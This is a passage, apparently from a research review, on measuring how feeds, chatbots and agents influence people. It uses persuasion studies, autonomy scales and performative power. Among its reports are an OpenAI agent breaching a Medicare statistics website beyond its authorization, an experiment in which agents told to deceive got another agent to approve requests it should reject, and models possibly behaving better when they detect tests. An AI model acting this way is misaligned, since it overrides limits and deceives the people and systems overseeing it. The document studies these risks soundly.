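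Different chatbots did best at changing attitudes and at getting signatures. Instructions to supply facts about the issue were among the most effective at increasing support for a petition but the least effective at getting people to sign it, raising signing by 16.2 points. Instructions that let the chatbot combine several techniques, such as helping people plan exactly how they would act, raised it by 23.7 points. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was only 0.05. With so few combinations, the analysis could have missed a fairly strong correlation, but the result gives no reason to assume that a shift in opinion will produce a similar shift in behaviour.

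One likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A survey of opinions would miss the effect on supporters, since a chatbot can get them to act without changing what they think.

The contests with debaters and canvassers show that a chatbot can beat skilled people at persuading in text when someone has arranged the conversation. Velez's experiment comes closest to measuring how ordinary chatbot use influences people's politics, and it finds a very small effect. Sharma's transcripts show where ordinary use looks risky, but they have no comparison group. Whether chatbots also change what people do is clear only for small actions that people can take within minutes of a conversation, such as signing a petition or giving away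 part of a £1 bonus.

No study here uses a proper comparison group to measure how ordinary chatbot use affects people's behaviour. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning people different versions of the assistant they already use, then checking a year later what they had bought, which relationships they had ended and whether they had voted.

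## How agents affect people, and where autonomy is the better guide to risk

An AI system can harm people without changing what they believe or want. For example, a shopping agent with access to a bank account could empty it while the owner slept. A system's autonomy level gives some indication of the risk of this kind of harm, which studies of persuasion would not detect.

### Why risk rises as people give up control

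In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the more control people give up to an agent, the more risks to people arise, and they use the bank account as one example. Their five-level scale ranks systems by how much of a program's course the language model decides. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's answer. At the middle levels, the model chooses between fixed paths, picks tools and their inputs, or decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without preset limits, and Mitchell and colleagues think nobody should build such systems.

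One review of research and product marketing examines how 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, fare as an AI system's autonomy increases. Risk grows with autonomy partly because mistakes compound. A chat advisor that gets a fact wrong gives its user a wrong answer, whereas an agent may base its next ten steps on the mistake. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and nothing corrects the errors, a 50-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time.

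Autonomy also matters to risk because an agent needs access to accounts and files to be useful, and anyone who hijacks it gets the same access. Developers write safeguards for the actions they foresee, but steps that each look safe can still combine into something harmful. At the lower four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could cause breaches they didn't foresee.

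Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people had to compare different warning systems to discover the error.

The argument is about what could go wrong and includes no count of actual harms. Mitchell and colleagues think that humanlike conversation can lead to over-reliance, addiction and misplaced trust at every level, including the lowest, where a program only prints text.

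The expected harm from an agent's actions can be written as

*H* = *n* × *q* × (1 − *s*) × *h*

where *n* is the number of actions, *q* the share that would be harmful, *s* the share of harmful actions that someone stops in time, and *h* the average harm from one that goes through. An autonomy level is mostly information about *s*. Suppose a person who approves every action catches 90% of the harmful ones. Without that approval, ten times as many go through.

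Some actions happen too fast for anyone to step in. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a driverless car that has to avoid an accident. Other actions leave time for a check, but the user isn't there to make it. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes users who hand over a task and turn to other things while the agent sends emails and pays deposits that are hard to undo. People also can't refuse a step they never hear about, and they often use an agent because they don't want to spell out every step in advance.

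An autonomy level is much less informative about *q* and *h*. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude rate nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a system is running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
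| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

These groups come from the extremes of the data, so they don't show how closely autonomy and risk are related overall. Some of the actions may also have been simulations. The groups are still compatible with Mitchell's argument, since moving chemicals would presumably be riskier if nobody had told the agent which container to move. Although autonomy is a poor guide to which tasks are dangerous, it is a good guide to how the risk of a given task changes when people stop checking it.

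### The Medicare portal breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages released to parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then got into the Medicare website and took both public and non-public data.

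Nobody had authorized this or was in a position to stop it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

The known direct effects on people were small. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. However, OpenAI was reviewing its own agent, and the government has not released its full report. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information the agent took has since become public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calls the direct implications "minor" but the incident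 "completely unacceptable" in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and warns that the implications could be more serious in other areas. His government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and plans a regulator with the power to penalize AI companies.

The breach had almost no visible effect on people's beliefs, wants or behaviour, apart from the government's own reaction, but it still mattered. If the agent had reached a different system, the same failure could have exposed patient records, and it would have taken just as long to come to light. Autonomy was the right warning sign here, although a high autonomy level wouldn't have distinguished this run from the huge number of others in OpenAI's review. The missing safeguards were also part of the cause.

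### How much autonomy users grant

People seem to give agents more autonomy as they gain experience with them. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

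The median agent turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Across a wider range of agents that other companies had built on Claude, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved. That share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, so people appeared to be less involved when the agent's work was harder to follow.

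Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, someone whose agent takes 1,000 actions a week could check all the irreversible ones by approving about eight actions, if software could reliably identify them. Claude made all these classifications by looking at each action in isolation, and Anthropic could not see whether a person reviewed the results later.

The February figures on approval predate a change to Claude Code's default. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would review actions by default on most plans, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. In October, the company said it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps.

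This complicates the case for autonomy levels. Anthropic says that in its tests the automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. If that holds in everyday use, replacing manual review with the automated check raises both *s* and the agent's autonomy level, because the level counts only checks by people. A person who approves actions by reflex may protect the user less than a good filter does. The filter also has to withstand influence from whatever the agent gives it to read, and that influence doesn't involve people.

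### Agents that influence other agents

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one AI agent can talk another into a decision it should not make. In three of the five settings, an agent submitted a request to a second agent, which had to judge it against a written policy. Each request contained a good reason to reject it. The researchers told the first agent to get approval by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without that instruction.

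Instructing the agent to deceive raised the approval rate by about 31 percentage points, instructing it to persuade by about 19, and instructing it to coerce by about 6. These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat, because the agent could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. The methods also overlapped, as more than half of the conversations meant for honest persuasion contained a false claim.

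In another setting, two agents arranged a meeting for their users. When one agent had instructions to deceive, it got its preferred time in about 70% of runs, up from about 3%. If the other agent's user had been a real person, they would have found an inconvenient meeting in their calendar, although nobody had tried to persuade them of anything.

Smith and colleagues told the agents to behave this way, so the study shows what agents can do to each other, but not how often they do it unprompted. The agents may also have recognized that they were in a test. The results are still relevant to both measures. When software approves actions, one agent's influence over another helps determine which actions happen without a human check. People feel the consequences only when those actions reach them, as with the meeting.

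### Choices that people hand over

Agents can also influence people by choosing for them. Suppose a million people want wireless earbuds and 20% would buy a particular brand if left to themselves. A recommender that lists the brand first raises this to only 30%, because most people still scroll past it. A shopping agent that favours the brand and completes the purchase raises it to 60%. The recommender changes 100,000 purchases and the agent changes 400,000.

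The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a good reason to expect autonomy and influence to rise together for purchases: nobody gets a chance to turn down the agent's choice. The agent would still have no influence on a buyer who specified exactly the earbuds she would have picked anyway. Most people who ended up with the favoured brand would probably feel no more strongly about it than before, at least until they had used it for a while.

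In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) suggest that people can safely delegate a choice when they can state their preferences in advance, an agent can check the result, and mistakes are minor or reversible. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions, while planning a honeymoon meets none. For family health insurance, which falls in between, they would have the agent narrow the options and a person decide. The authors work at Spotify, and the paper gives a framework but no data on what people actually delegate.

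They expect companies to start competing for agents' attention as they now compete for people's, including by inflating product data. An advertisement shown to a person can carry a label, but if an agent reads the listings and the buyer sees only the receipt, the buyer will find it harder to tell whether the agent chose the product for its quality or because someone paid to promote it.

One example is a morning briefing on AI policy that an agent would put together. The agent does the job of a feed, and its influence on the reader depends on which stories it includes and how it summarizes them. Its ability to run unattended for hours matters only because nobody reviews the selection.

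Handing over decisions isn't necessarily a loss of human autonomy, since it can free people to act on what matters more to them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes ethnographic research with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. They consistently associated continued use with being more able to act for themselves, and this often outweighed their worries about accuracy. Because the participants were all daily users, the research would have missed people who felt worse off and stopped. People can also feel in control even when a system has changed what they want.

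Many agents leave the final decision to a person. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 92.5% of the deployed agents mainly served human users, often experts who made or verified the final decision. For example, some agents help nurses with insurance authorizations. The users act on what the agent tells them, so the agent partly works as an advisor.

The same is true of coding agents. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to let the user choose between proposed approaches. The user chooses from a list that Claude wrote, much like the doctor who sees only the 50 scans that the software picked. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which gives it many chances to affect how they work but few to affect their political views, since most of that time is spent on code.

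### Conversation and delegation in practice

How far agents have overtaken chat advisors depends on whether one counts people or output. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared use of ChatGPT with use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. Most of them work at OpenAI, which gave them access to its usage data up to June 2026.

| Group | Share of users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of the text both products generated |
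|---|---|---|
| People on personal plans | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People on business plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

On personal plans, the few people who use Codex get at least 16 times as much text from it as the average user gets from both products together. The number of weekly Codex users also grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, with the fastest growth among non-developers. The gap in reach between chat and agents may therefore shrink quickly.

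The volume of text an AI system writes is a poor proxy for its influence on people. Much of what Codex writes is code, which other software runs and nobody may ever read in full. A ChatGPT user who asks whether to leave her husband might get 300 words back and act on them. The number of users is more relevant to aggregate influence, and in mid-2026 ChatGPT had far more personal users than Codex.

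*The Shift to Agentic AI* also finds that people mostly ask Codex to do work, whereas in an earlier study nearly half of ChatGPT prompts asked for information or advice. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) reports that computer-based work is the main use of agents that can act. People use chatbots for a much wider range of subjects, including those where advice is personal.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorted about 245,000 chatbot conversations by who was in charge. The human led in 72%, and the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. The autonomous share was highest for tasks such as making slides and converting documents, and only 4.9% for personal medical guidance.

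Judged by the AI's autonomy level, people who ask a chatbot about their health are firmly in control, because they decide what to ask and what to do about the answer. But medical advice can change whether someone sees a doctor, while a slide deck that a chatbot made alone may matter to nobody outside one meeting.

None of these usage studies compares the aggregate influence of agents and chat advisors. They measure who uses the products, for what, and with how much supervision, but not how the products affect those people. We therefore can't yet replace the invented example of a feed, a chat advisor and a campaigning agent with real totals, or tell from usage figures alone which of the three would have the most influence.

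### One product with several levels

Deciding which products belong in such a comparison is getting harder. Johnston and colleagues call ChatGPT conversational and Codex agentic for convenience, but in one week of June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool, such as a web search, and about 40% of Codex turns used none. A person might ask an assistant whether their knee pain is serious, then have it find a physiotherapist and book an appointment. The autonomy level rises during the conversation, but the advice that led to the booking came at the start, when the level was lowest.

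Memory connects these steps over time. An assistant that remembers last month's conversation about the knee can bring it up again or search for clinics with it in mind. Memory lets a system act on things a person said long ago and may have forgotten, though Akbulut's five-day experiment suggested that it doesn't automatically make an advisor more persuasive.

Recommenders are changing as well, because some of their users are now software agents. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect recommenders to serve both people who browse and agents that act for them. If an assistant compiles someone's morning news from a publisher's recommendations, it selects from stories the recommender has already selected. A slant at either stage can reach the reader. Even if the assistant were graded as highly autonomous and the recommender as barely autonomous, she could not tell from those grades which of them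 had changed her mind.

Chai and Railton doubt that any single scale can rank agents, and prefer to describe each one by a profile of capacities, including autonomy. A profile would suit a merged assistant better than one grade for the whole product, but it would still describe the assistant and leave out what happens to its users.

Suppose an AI assistant pays a woman's bills and writes her morning briefing. Its autonomy level helps her decide how closely to supervise the payments, because that depends on what the assistant could do before anyone had a chance to stop it. The level doesn't help her judge the briefing, because for that she needs to know how her views differ from what they would have been if she had read something else. A wrong payment will appear on her next bank statement, but she may not notice that a briefing is slanted even if she reads every word.

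## How influence can be measured

Nobody can know exactly how much the assistant changed the woman, because her year can't be rerun with a different briefing. Researchers can estimate the average change across many people by giving some of them a different version of a system. They have to decide whose change to count, what kind of change to count, and which alternative to compare it with. Performative power is a measure that includes all three choices.

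### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, wanted to judge a digital platform's power without first defining its market or finding a price for a service that people use free of charge. They consider only how far the platform could move people by changing its algorithm:

*P* = max over *f* in *F* of (1/*n*) Σ E[ dist( *z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*) ) ]

- *u* is one person in a population of *n*, and Σ adds up over all of them.
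- *z*(*u*) is what the investigator records about that person under the current system.
- *F* is the set of changes the company could make, and *f* is one of them.
- *z*(*u*, *f*) is what the investigator would have recorded if the company had made change *f*.
- "dist" is a distance between the two records, and E averages over chance.

*P* is therefore the average distance that people would move under whichever available change moves them furthest.

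The investigator has to choose everything on the right-hand side. On a video platform, the population could be the viewers or the people who make the videos. An investigator worried about radicalization might record how many hours each viewer spends on radical videos, and the distance would be the difference in hours. For creators, the record might contain the length and type of their videos, and the distance could reflect what it costs creators to change their videos or how much the changes hurt viewers. Each choice gives a different number, so nobody can state YouTube's performative power without first making these choices.

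In the invented example below, the population is four viewers, the record is the hours of political video each watches per week, and the company has two alternative rankings.

| | Current ranking | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Viewer 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Viewer 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Viewer 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Average signed change | | +1 | 0 |
| Average distance | | 1 | 2 |

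If these are the only changes the company can make, its performative power is 2 hours, because Ranking B has the largest effect. An experimenter who tests only Ranking A will find a change of 1 hour and can conclude that performative power is at least 1 hour. Any single experiment can only establish a minimum, because an untested change might have a larger effect. Meta could therefore have a lot of performative power over political attitudes even though switching its users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on those attitudes.

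An experimenter who tests Ranking B and compares averages will find no effect, because the changes of +2 and −2 cancel. The average distance avoids this problem because distances are never negative, but an experiment can't observe it directly. Each viewer gets either the old ranking or the new one, and nobody knows what the same person would have watched with the other. The experiment does give the average signed change, whose size can never exceed the average distance, so it can understate performative power even for the one change it tests.

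Researchers can measure some of the movement that an average hides if they know in advance which way different people are likely to move. Velez and colleagues did this in an experiment on universal basic income (UBI), in which a chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. The single open conversation moved people who had supported UBI by 0.42 standard deviations (SD) and people who had opposed it by 0.22 SD, each towards the other side. If the two groups were equally large, average support for UBI would have fallen by only 0.10 SD, although the average shift was 0.32 SD. The researchers avoided this cancellation by counting every move towards the chatbot's side as positive. Splitting people into many tiny groups would not work as well, because each group's average would be noisy and random differences would look like real movement.

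### What a company gains from performative power

The true-crime feed earned more clicks by making its viewer easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove a limit on what a company can gain in this way. Suppose the company wants to make its prediction errors as small as possible. It could simply fit its model to existing data, or it could also take into account how the model will change people. The extra error from simply fitting existing data is at most

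4 × *L* × *P*

where *L* is the most that the error can change when a person's data move by one unit. With *L* = 1 and *P* = 0.01, steering people could reduce the error by no more than 0.04. With *P* = 0 it couldn't reduce it at all, and the company would have to take people as it finds them.

This would be a useful reassurance about a company with little performative power, but it requires an upper bound on *P*. Experiments provide only a lower bound, so a regulator who finds that *P* is at least 0.01 still doesn't know how much the company could gain.

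The same paper models how competition affects performative power. In the model, people put effort into qualifying for a service, as a video creator might change a video so that the platform promotes it. A company gains power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, and loses power when people have good alternatives. If two companies offer perfect substitutes, each one's performative power can fall to zero. That result depends on people choosing the better of the two offers. It probably applies quite well to creators, who notice how much work a platform requires, and less well to viewers, who can't compare two feeds by how much each would change their opinions.

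In another version, users split evenly among several companies, and each company has an equal share of the power a monopoly would have. If the companies collude, together they have as much power as the monopoly. Chat advisors with the same bias might come close to that combined power without any agreement between their developers.

### Swapping two search results

To use the formula on a real platform, an investigator needs a change whose effect is easy to measure. Hardt and colleagues suggest swapping the top two items on a page. A platform ranks items by a score it computes for each viewer, so it could swap the top two for everyone at once by slightly adjusting the scores. Because the company could do this, its performative power is at least as large as the swap's effect. The investigator therefore only needs to measure how many clicks an item loses when it drops from first place to second.

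Sometimes researchers have already measured this influence. In 2015, Narayanan and Kalyanam used search ads whose scores were close to the cutoff for the top slot to estimate how that slot affects clicks. They found that the top slot added 0.0048 clicks each time an ad appeared, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's average of 0.0233. Performative power over these clicks is therefore at least 0.0048.

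Going from one viewer to the whole population requires assuming that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person does. This is reasonable for clicks on ads, since people seldom watch each other search, but much less reasonable for political opinions, because people talk about what they have read.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment of this kind on Google and Bing without either company's help. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of real searches before they appeared on the screen. The rearranging took about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

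Moving Google's top result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%. The browser extension that moved the results could also hide ads and Google's shopping boxes, so the researchers could work out how many clicks these take from the results below them.

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the top result loses |
|---|---|
| Down one place, all searches | 44% |
| Down two places, all searches | Over 50% |
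| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box added | 44% |
| Down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
| Down one place, ads and shopping box added | 66% |

The last four rows cover only searches where a shopping box would normally appear, which made up 3.2% of the data. In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. Relevance still mattered, because Google's top choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

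The participants were people the researchers had contacted themselves, so they may not be typical. However, in the antitrust case that prompted the study, the European Commission reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom. Another reason to treat the figures as a minimum is that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues made only modest changes, so that people would go on searching as usual. An earlier experiment on Bing, which formed part of the Commission's case, had to stop after a week because the changes made the results so much worse. Researchers who want to observe natural behaviour can usually test only the mildest changes a company could make.

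These numbers cover only searches on the platform. To extend them to a larger population, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, multiply the effect by the share of the population that it applies to. They consider a price comparison site and assume that 80% of its visitors from search engines come through Google, and that the site is among the top two results for 70% of those. They take 80% of the 66% loss as a cautious average effect for those two positions. Google could then influence

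0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the site's search traffic. A large effect on a few visitors, or a tiny effect on nearly all of them, would give a much smaller figure.

Companies can easily use the same arithmetic to look less powerful. Suppose a feed moves 10 million active users by 0.12 SD. If the company averages this over 50 million accounts, 40 million of them dormant, the average falls to 0.024 SD, though the total change is the same. A company could also propose only a short list of harmless changes for testing, or record only clicks when the concern is about beliefs. An outside investigator should therefore choose the population, the changes to test and the outcome to measure.

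A high score for performative power doesn't show that influencing people would harm them. Hardt and colleagues call performative power a potential for harm, and say that inferring harm from it requires further argument.

### Comparing three real effects

The experiments on X and on the UBI chatbot measured actual changes and reported them in standard deviations (SD). Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm moved political attitudes by 0.12 SD. Velez and colleagues found a change of 0.034 SD after eight weeks of covert chat and 0.36 SD after one overt conversation. They compare the covert effect to the effect of campaign advertisements on how much voters like a candidate.

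The figure of 0.034 is an average over everyone who had the covert assistant, including the 40% who never had a conversation in which UBI came up. If those conversations were the only way the assistant could change anyone's view of UBI, the average effect on the other 60% was

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

The researchers' own estimate is 0.068 because they divide by 51% rather than 60%. To get 51%, they count only conversations in which the assistant argued for its assigned side, and subtract the few people in the other groups who heard such arguments anyway. Both calculations would be wrong if the secret instructions also affected people in another way, such as by making the assistant's answers about jobs gloomier.

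The 0.034 figure applies to everyone who uses a covert assistant, and the 0.057 figure only to those who hear the argument. If 10 million people use the assistant, the total effect is 10 million × 0.034, or 340,000 SDs summed over people. Multiplying the 6 million who hear the argument by 0.057 gives about the same total. Multiplying all 10 million by 0.057 would count an effect on 4 million people who never hear it.

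The next table uses invented reach figures for all three effects.

| System | Average effect | Assumed reach | Total effect | Total at the ends of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's algorithm, newly switched on | 0.12 SD | 10 million | 1.2 million | 0.4 to 2.1 million |
| Covert chat for eight weeks | 0.034 SD | 50 million | 1.7 million | 0 to 3.5 million |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 SD | 1 million | 0.36 million | 0.31 to 0.41 million |

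With these assumptions, the overt conversation has the largest effect per person but the smallest total effect. The covert assistant has a larger total than the feed only because its assumed reach is five times the feed's, and its total would be smaller if that ratio were below about 3.5. Even at the assumed reach, the intervals for the feed and the covert assistant overlap so much that either could have the larger total.

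Better estimates of reach would still not produce a fair ranking, because a standard deviation represents a different size of opinion shift in each study. In the UBI study, it was about 1.4 points on a five-point scale. In the X study, it was one unit on an index with no natural scale, which combined questions about policy priorities, Donald Trump and Ukraine. People may also have firmer views about Trump than about UBI.

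The direction of the changes also matters. X's algorithm moved people mostly one way, while the chatbot moved people in opposite directions, so much of its total effect would cancel out in a referendum. A company trying to win a referendum would have its chatbot argue the same side to everyone, which the experiment didn't test.

The populations also differ. The effect of 0.12 SD applies only to people who switched from X's chronological feed, so multiplying it by all of X's users would assume that they were all about to start using the algorithmic feed for the first time. Gauthier and colleagues also expect smaller effects on people who seldom use X. The chatbot study paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the assistant more chances to persuade them than usual.

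Finally, the researchers measured the overt conversation's effect within minutes and the feed's effect after seven weeks of use. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar people to a feed, a covert assistant or an overt conversation, then ask them all the same questions on the same later date. Until someone runs that comparison, we can say that a persuasive conversation has a large immediate effect on the person, but we can't say which kind of system changes a population most.

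### Turning a rate into a count

Some kinds of influence are rare and serious, and an average would hide them. A developer might find that one conversation in 1,000 shows signs of encouraging a delusion. This looks reassuring as a percentage, but across 100 million conversations it comes to

100,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 100,000 conversations

At a rate of one incident in every 1,500 conversations, 300 million conversations would include 200,000 incidents. If the number of conversations doubles and the rate stays the same, the number of incidents doubles too. A company can truthfully report that its chatbot is getting safer while the number of incidents rises, if use grows enough to outweigh the drop in the rate.

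The count covers conversations, not people. If each affected user had five such conversations, 100,000 conversations would involve 20,000 users. Regulators would face a different problem if 20,000 people kept returning to a chatbot that reinforces their delusions than if 100,000 people each had one such conversation.

When an event is rare, false detections can also outnumber real ones. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations is a real case, and a classifier catches every real case but also wrongly flags nine of every 10,000 harmless conversations. In 100 million conversations, it will flag about 100,000, of which only 10,000 will be real cases. Nine in ten flags will be wrong even though the classifier labels 99.9% of conversations correctly, so someone has to check a sample of the flagged conversations before publishing the count.

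Even a correct flag for potential disempowerment, like those in Sharma's study of Claude, doesn't establish harm, because the user might ignore the answer or might have believed the same thing anyway. Suppose 100,000 conversations are correctly flagged, and 30% of the people in them go on to act on a false belief. If a third of those people would have done so without the chatbot, it caused 20,000 of these outcomes. Flagging provides only the 100,000 figure. Finding the 30% requires following up with users, and finding the third requires a comparison group.

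Flags are still useful because they are often the earliest warning available. A developer can reduce the potential for harm before knowing how many people have been harmed.

### Testing behaviour before release

Experiments on people take months, so developers also want to test a model before anyone uses it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) provides 809 metrics for this, each describing a behaviour that experts or earlier benchmarks classify as good or bad for users. For example, when a student asks for help, a model should guide the student's reasoning, and it loses credit if it completes the work without explaining anything.

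For each metric, a language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the model being tested. Another language model then judges whether the behaviour being measured occurred. The researchers tested ten leading models in 48,540 conversations, with six for each model and metric. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. When human experts reviewed a sample, the majority agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. The kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667 out of a possible 1.

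A benchmark like this can reveal behaviour that develops over several turns, and it tests every model on the same scenarios. It can't show how people respond to that behaviour, because there are no people in the conversations. A harmful reply might have no effect on a sceptical user, and a reply that scores well might still change what someone wants. The scenarios are meant to put models under pressure, so the scores don't mean that models behave harmfully in nearly half of ordinary conversations. The scores also don't account for how many people use each model.

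Developers could raise their scores by training on the published metrics, which might improve the measured behaviours and leave others unchanged. A model might also behave better when it detects a test. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish the transcripts, so outsiders can check whether a high score reflects good advice or a few stock phrases that the judge scores highly. Keeping some scenarios secret would make it harder to train to the test, but outsiders could then check less of the evaluation.

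### Holdout groups and dependence

The most direct evidence about a product's long-term effects would come from a long-run holdout group, a random sample of users who go without a feature, or keep an older version of it, for a year or more. Over that time, researchers can see whether effects accumulate, fade or reverse. A platform with 100 million users could hold out 1% of them, or a million people. If a third of those people answered a simple survey, researchers would have enough data to detect the invented feed's shift of 0.02 points.

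A holdout group should start with new users, because the algorithm may already have had a lasting effect on existing ones. But even new users have friends who see the normal feed and talk about it. If a change spread to everyone this way, comparing the groups would not reveal it, even though it might be the most important change.

A company could make a holdout test look reassuring by giving the holdout group an old ranking that hardly differs from the new one, ending the test before slow effects appear, or measuring watch time but not beliefs. Registering the comparison, outcomes and end date in advance would prevent most of this, but outsiders would still need access to the results.

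Measures of dependence show how people manage without a system. Researchers could take an assistant away for a week and see which tasks people can no longer do, or insert wrong answers and see how often people accept them, much as Jones's experiment did. These results show how vulnerable people would be if the system made a mistake or its operator slanted it.

However, dependence and influence can occur separately. An accountant may be unable to work without a spreadsheet that has no effect on her opinions, while a single conversation with a chatbot can change someone's vote even if they never use it again. Companies could also lower their dependence scores by surveying light users, or by adding break reminders that people dismiss without reading. A withdrawal test is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but it may leave people without help they need, so researchers would have to exclude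 anyone who relies on the system for something urgent.

### What an agent can cause through others

Autonomy levels usually describe one agent at a time. An agent that can only write invoices seems fairly harmless, but if a second agent automatically pays every invoice it reads, the first can in effect spend money. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes counting this as part of the first agent's "effective autonomy", which consists of its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach through a chain of influence.

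To find these chains, a security team draws a graph with a link from one agent to another when two conditions hold. The agents must have a point of contact, either because one can write something that the other reads or because they can message each other. The actions that the two agents could combine must also lie far enough apart in the company. Parisel measures the distance between two actions as

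*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is how far down the organization chart the smallest unit containing both actions is, counting the whole company as 0. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top, so *D* is 1. With *F* at 1.75, the distance between a Finance action and an Engineering action is 1.75/8, or about 0.22. Two actions within the same small Finance team, where *D* is 3, are only about 0.014 apart.

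The resulting set of actions is a worst case. Parisel says that a link shows what a configuration would allow, not that one agent controls another or that anything has happened. Effective autonomy can therefore help people find dangerous combinations before an incident, but it does little to help them estimate how often incidents occur. Smith's experiments on agents that persuade other agents could help with those estimates.

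Whoever sets the security policy also sets the minimum distance for a link. Parisel's example sets it at 0.21875, exactly the distance between Finance and Engineering. Raising the minimum to 0.22 would remove every link at that distance, and the agents' effective autonomy would shrink even though the agents themselves had not changed. Parisel wants companies to record their reasons for the minimum they choose, which would at least make such a change visible to an auditor.

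The graph contains only agents, so a feed that influences millions of people but no software would have no links. One could add people to the graph, but a person can do so many things that even one reader would make the feed's effective autonomy enormous. A graph with people would be informative only if it included the probability that each person acts differently because of the feed, which experiments on influence try to measure.

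### A sample profile

Anyone creating a single influence score would have to decide how many slightly changed opinions equal one person's lasting delusion, and readers couldn't see how they had decided. Reporting the parts separately is more useful. In the profile below, persistence means how long a change lasts after exposure ends, and reversibility means whether anyone has found a way to undo it. The autonomy levels come from "Levels of AGI". The profile covers effects on users' beliefs, wants or behaviour in ordinary use.

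| | Feed: X's algorithm in 2023 | Chat advisor: ChatGPT | Agent: OpenAI's Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Level 2 | Level 2 | About Level 4, depending on settings |
| Reach | Total unknown; 76% of the active users in the experiment | 500 million people a week in spring 2025 | Total unknown; under 1% of people on personal plans in mid-2026 |
| Effect | 0.12 SD towards conservative positions after seven weeks, for people who switched to it | Unknown | Unknown |
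| Persistence | Unknown for people who switched to it, as nobody surveyed them again later | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reversibility | Seven weeks on the chronological feed did not reverse existing users' views; other methods untested | Unknown | Unknown |

The figures of 0.034 and 0.36 SD come from chatbots other than ChatGPT that researchers had told to change people's minds, so they indicate what an operator might achieve rather than how ChatGPT affects people in ordinary use. A fuller profile could list them separately as evidence of performative power. It would also have a row for each important outcome, because a feed's effect on sleep can't be inferred from its effect on political views.

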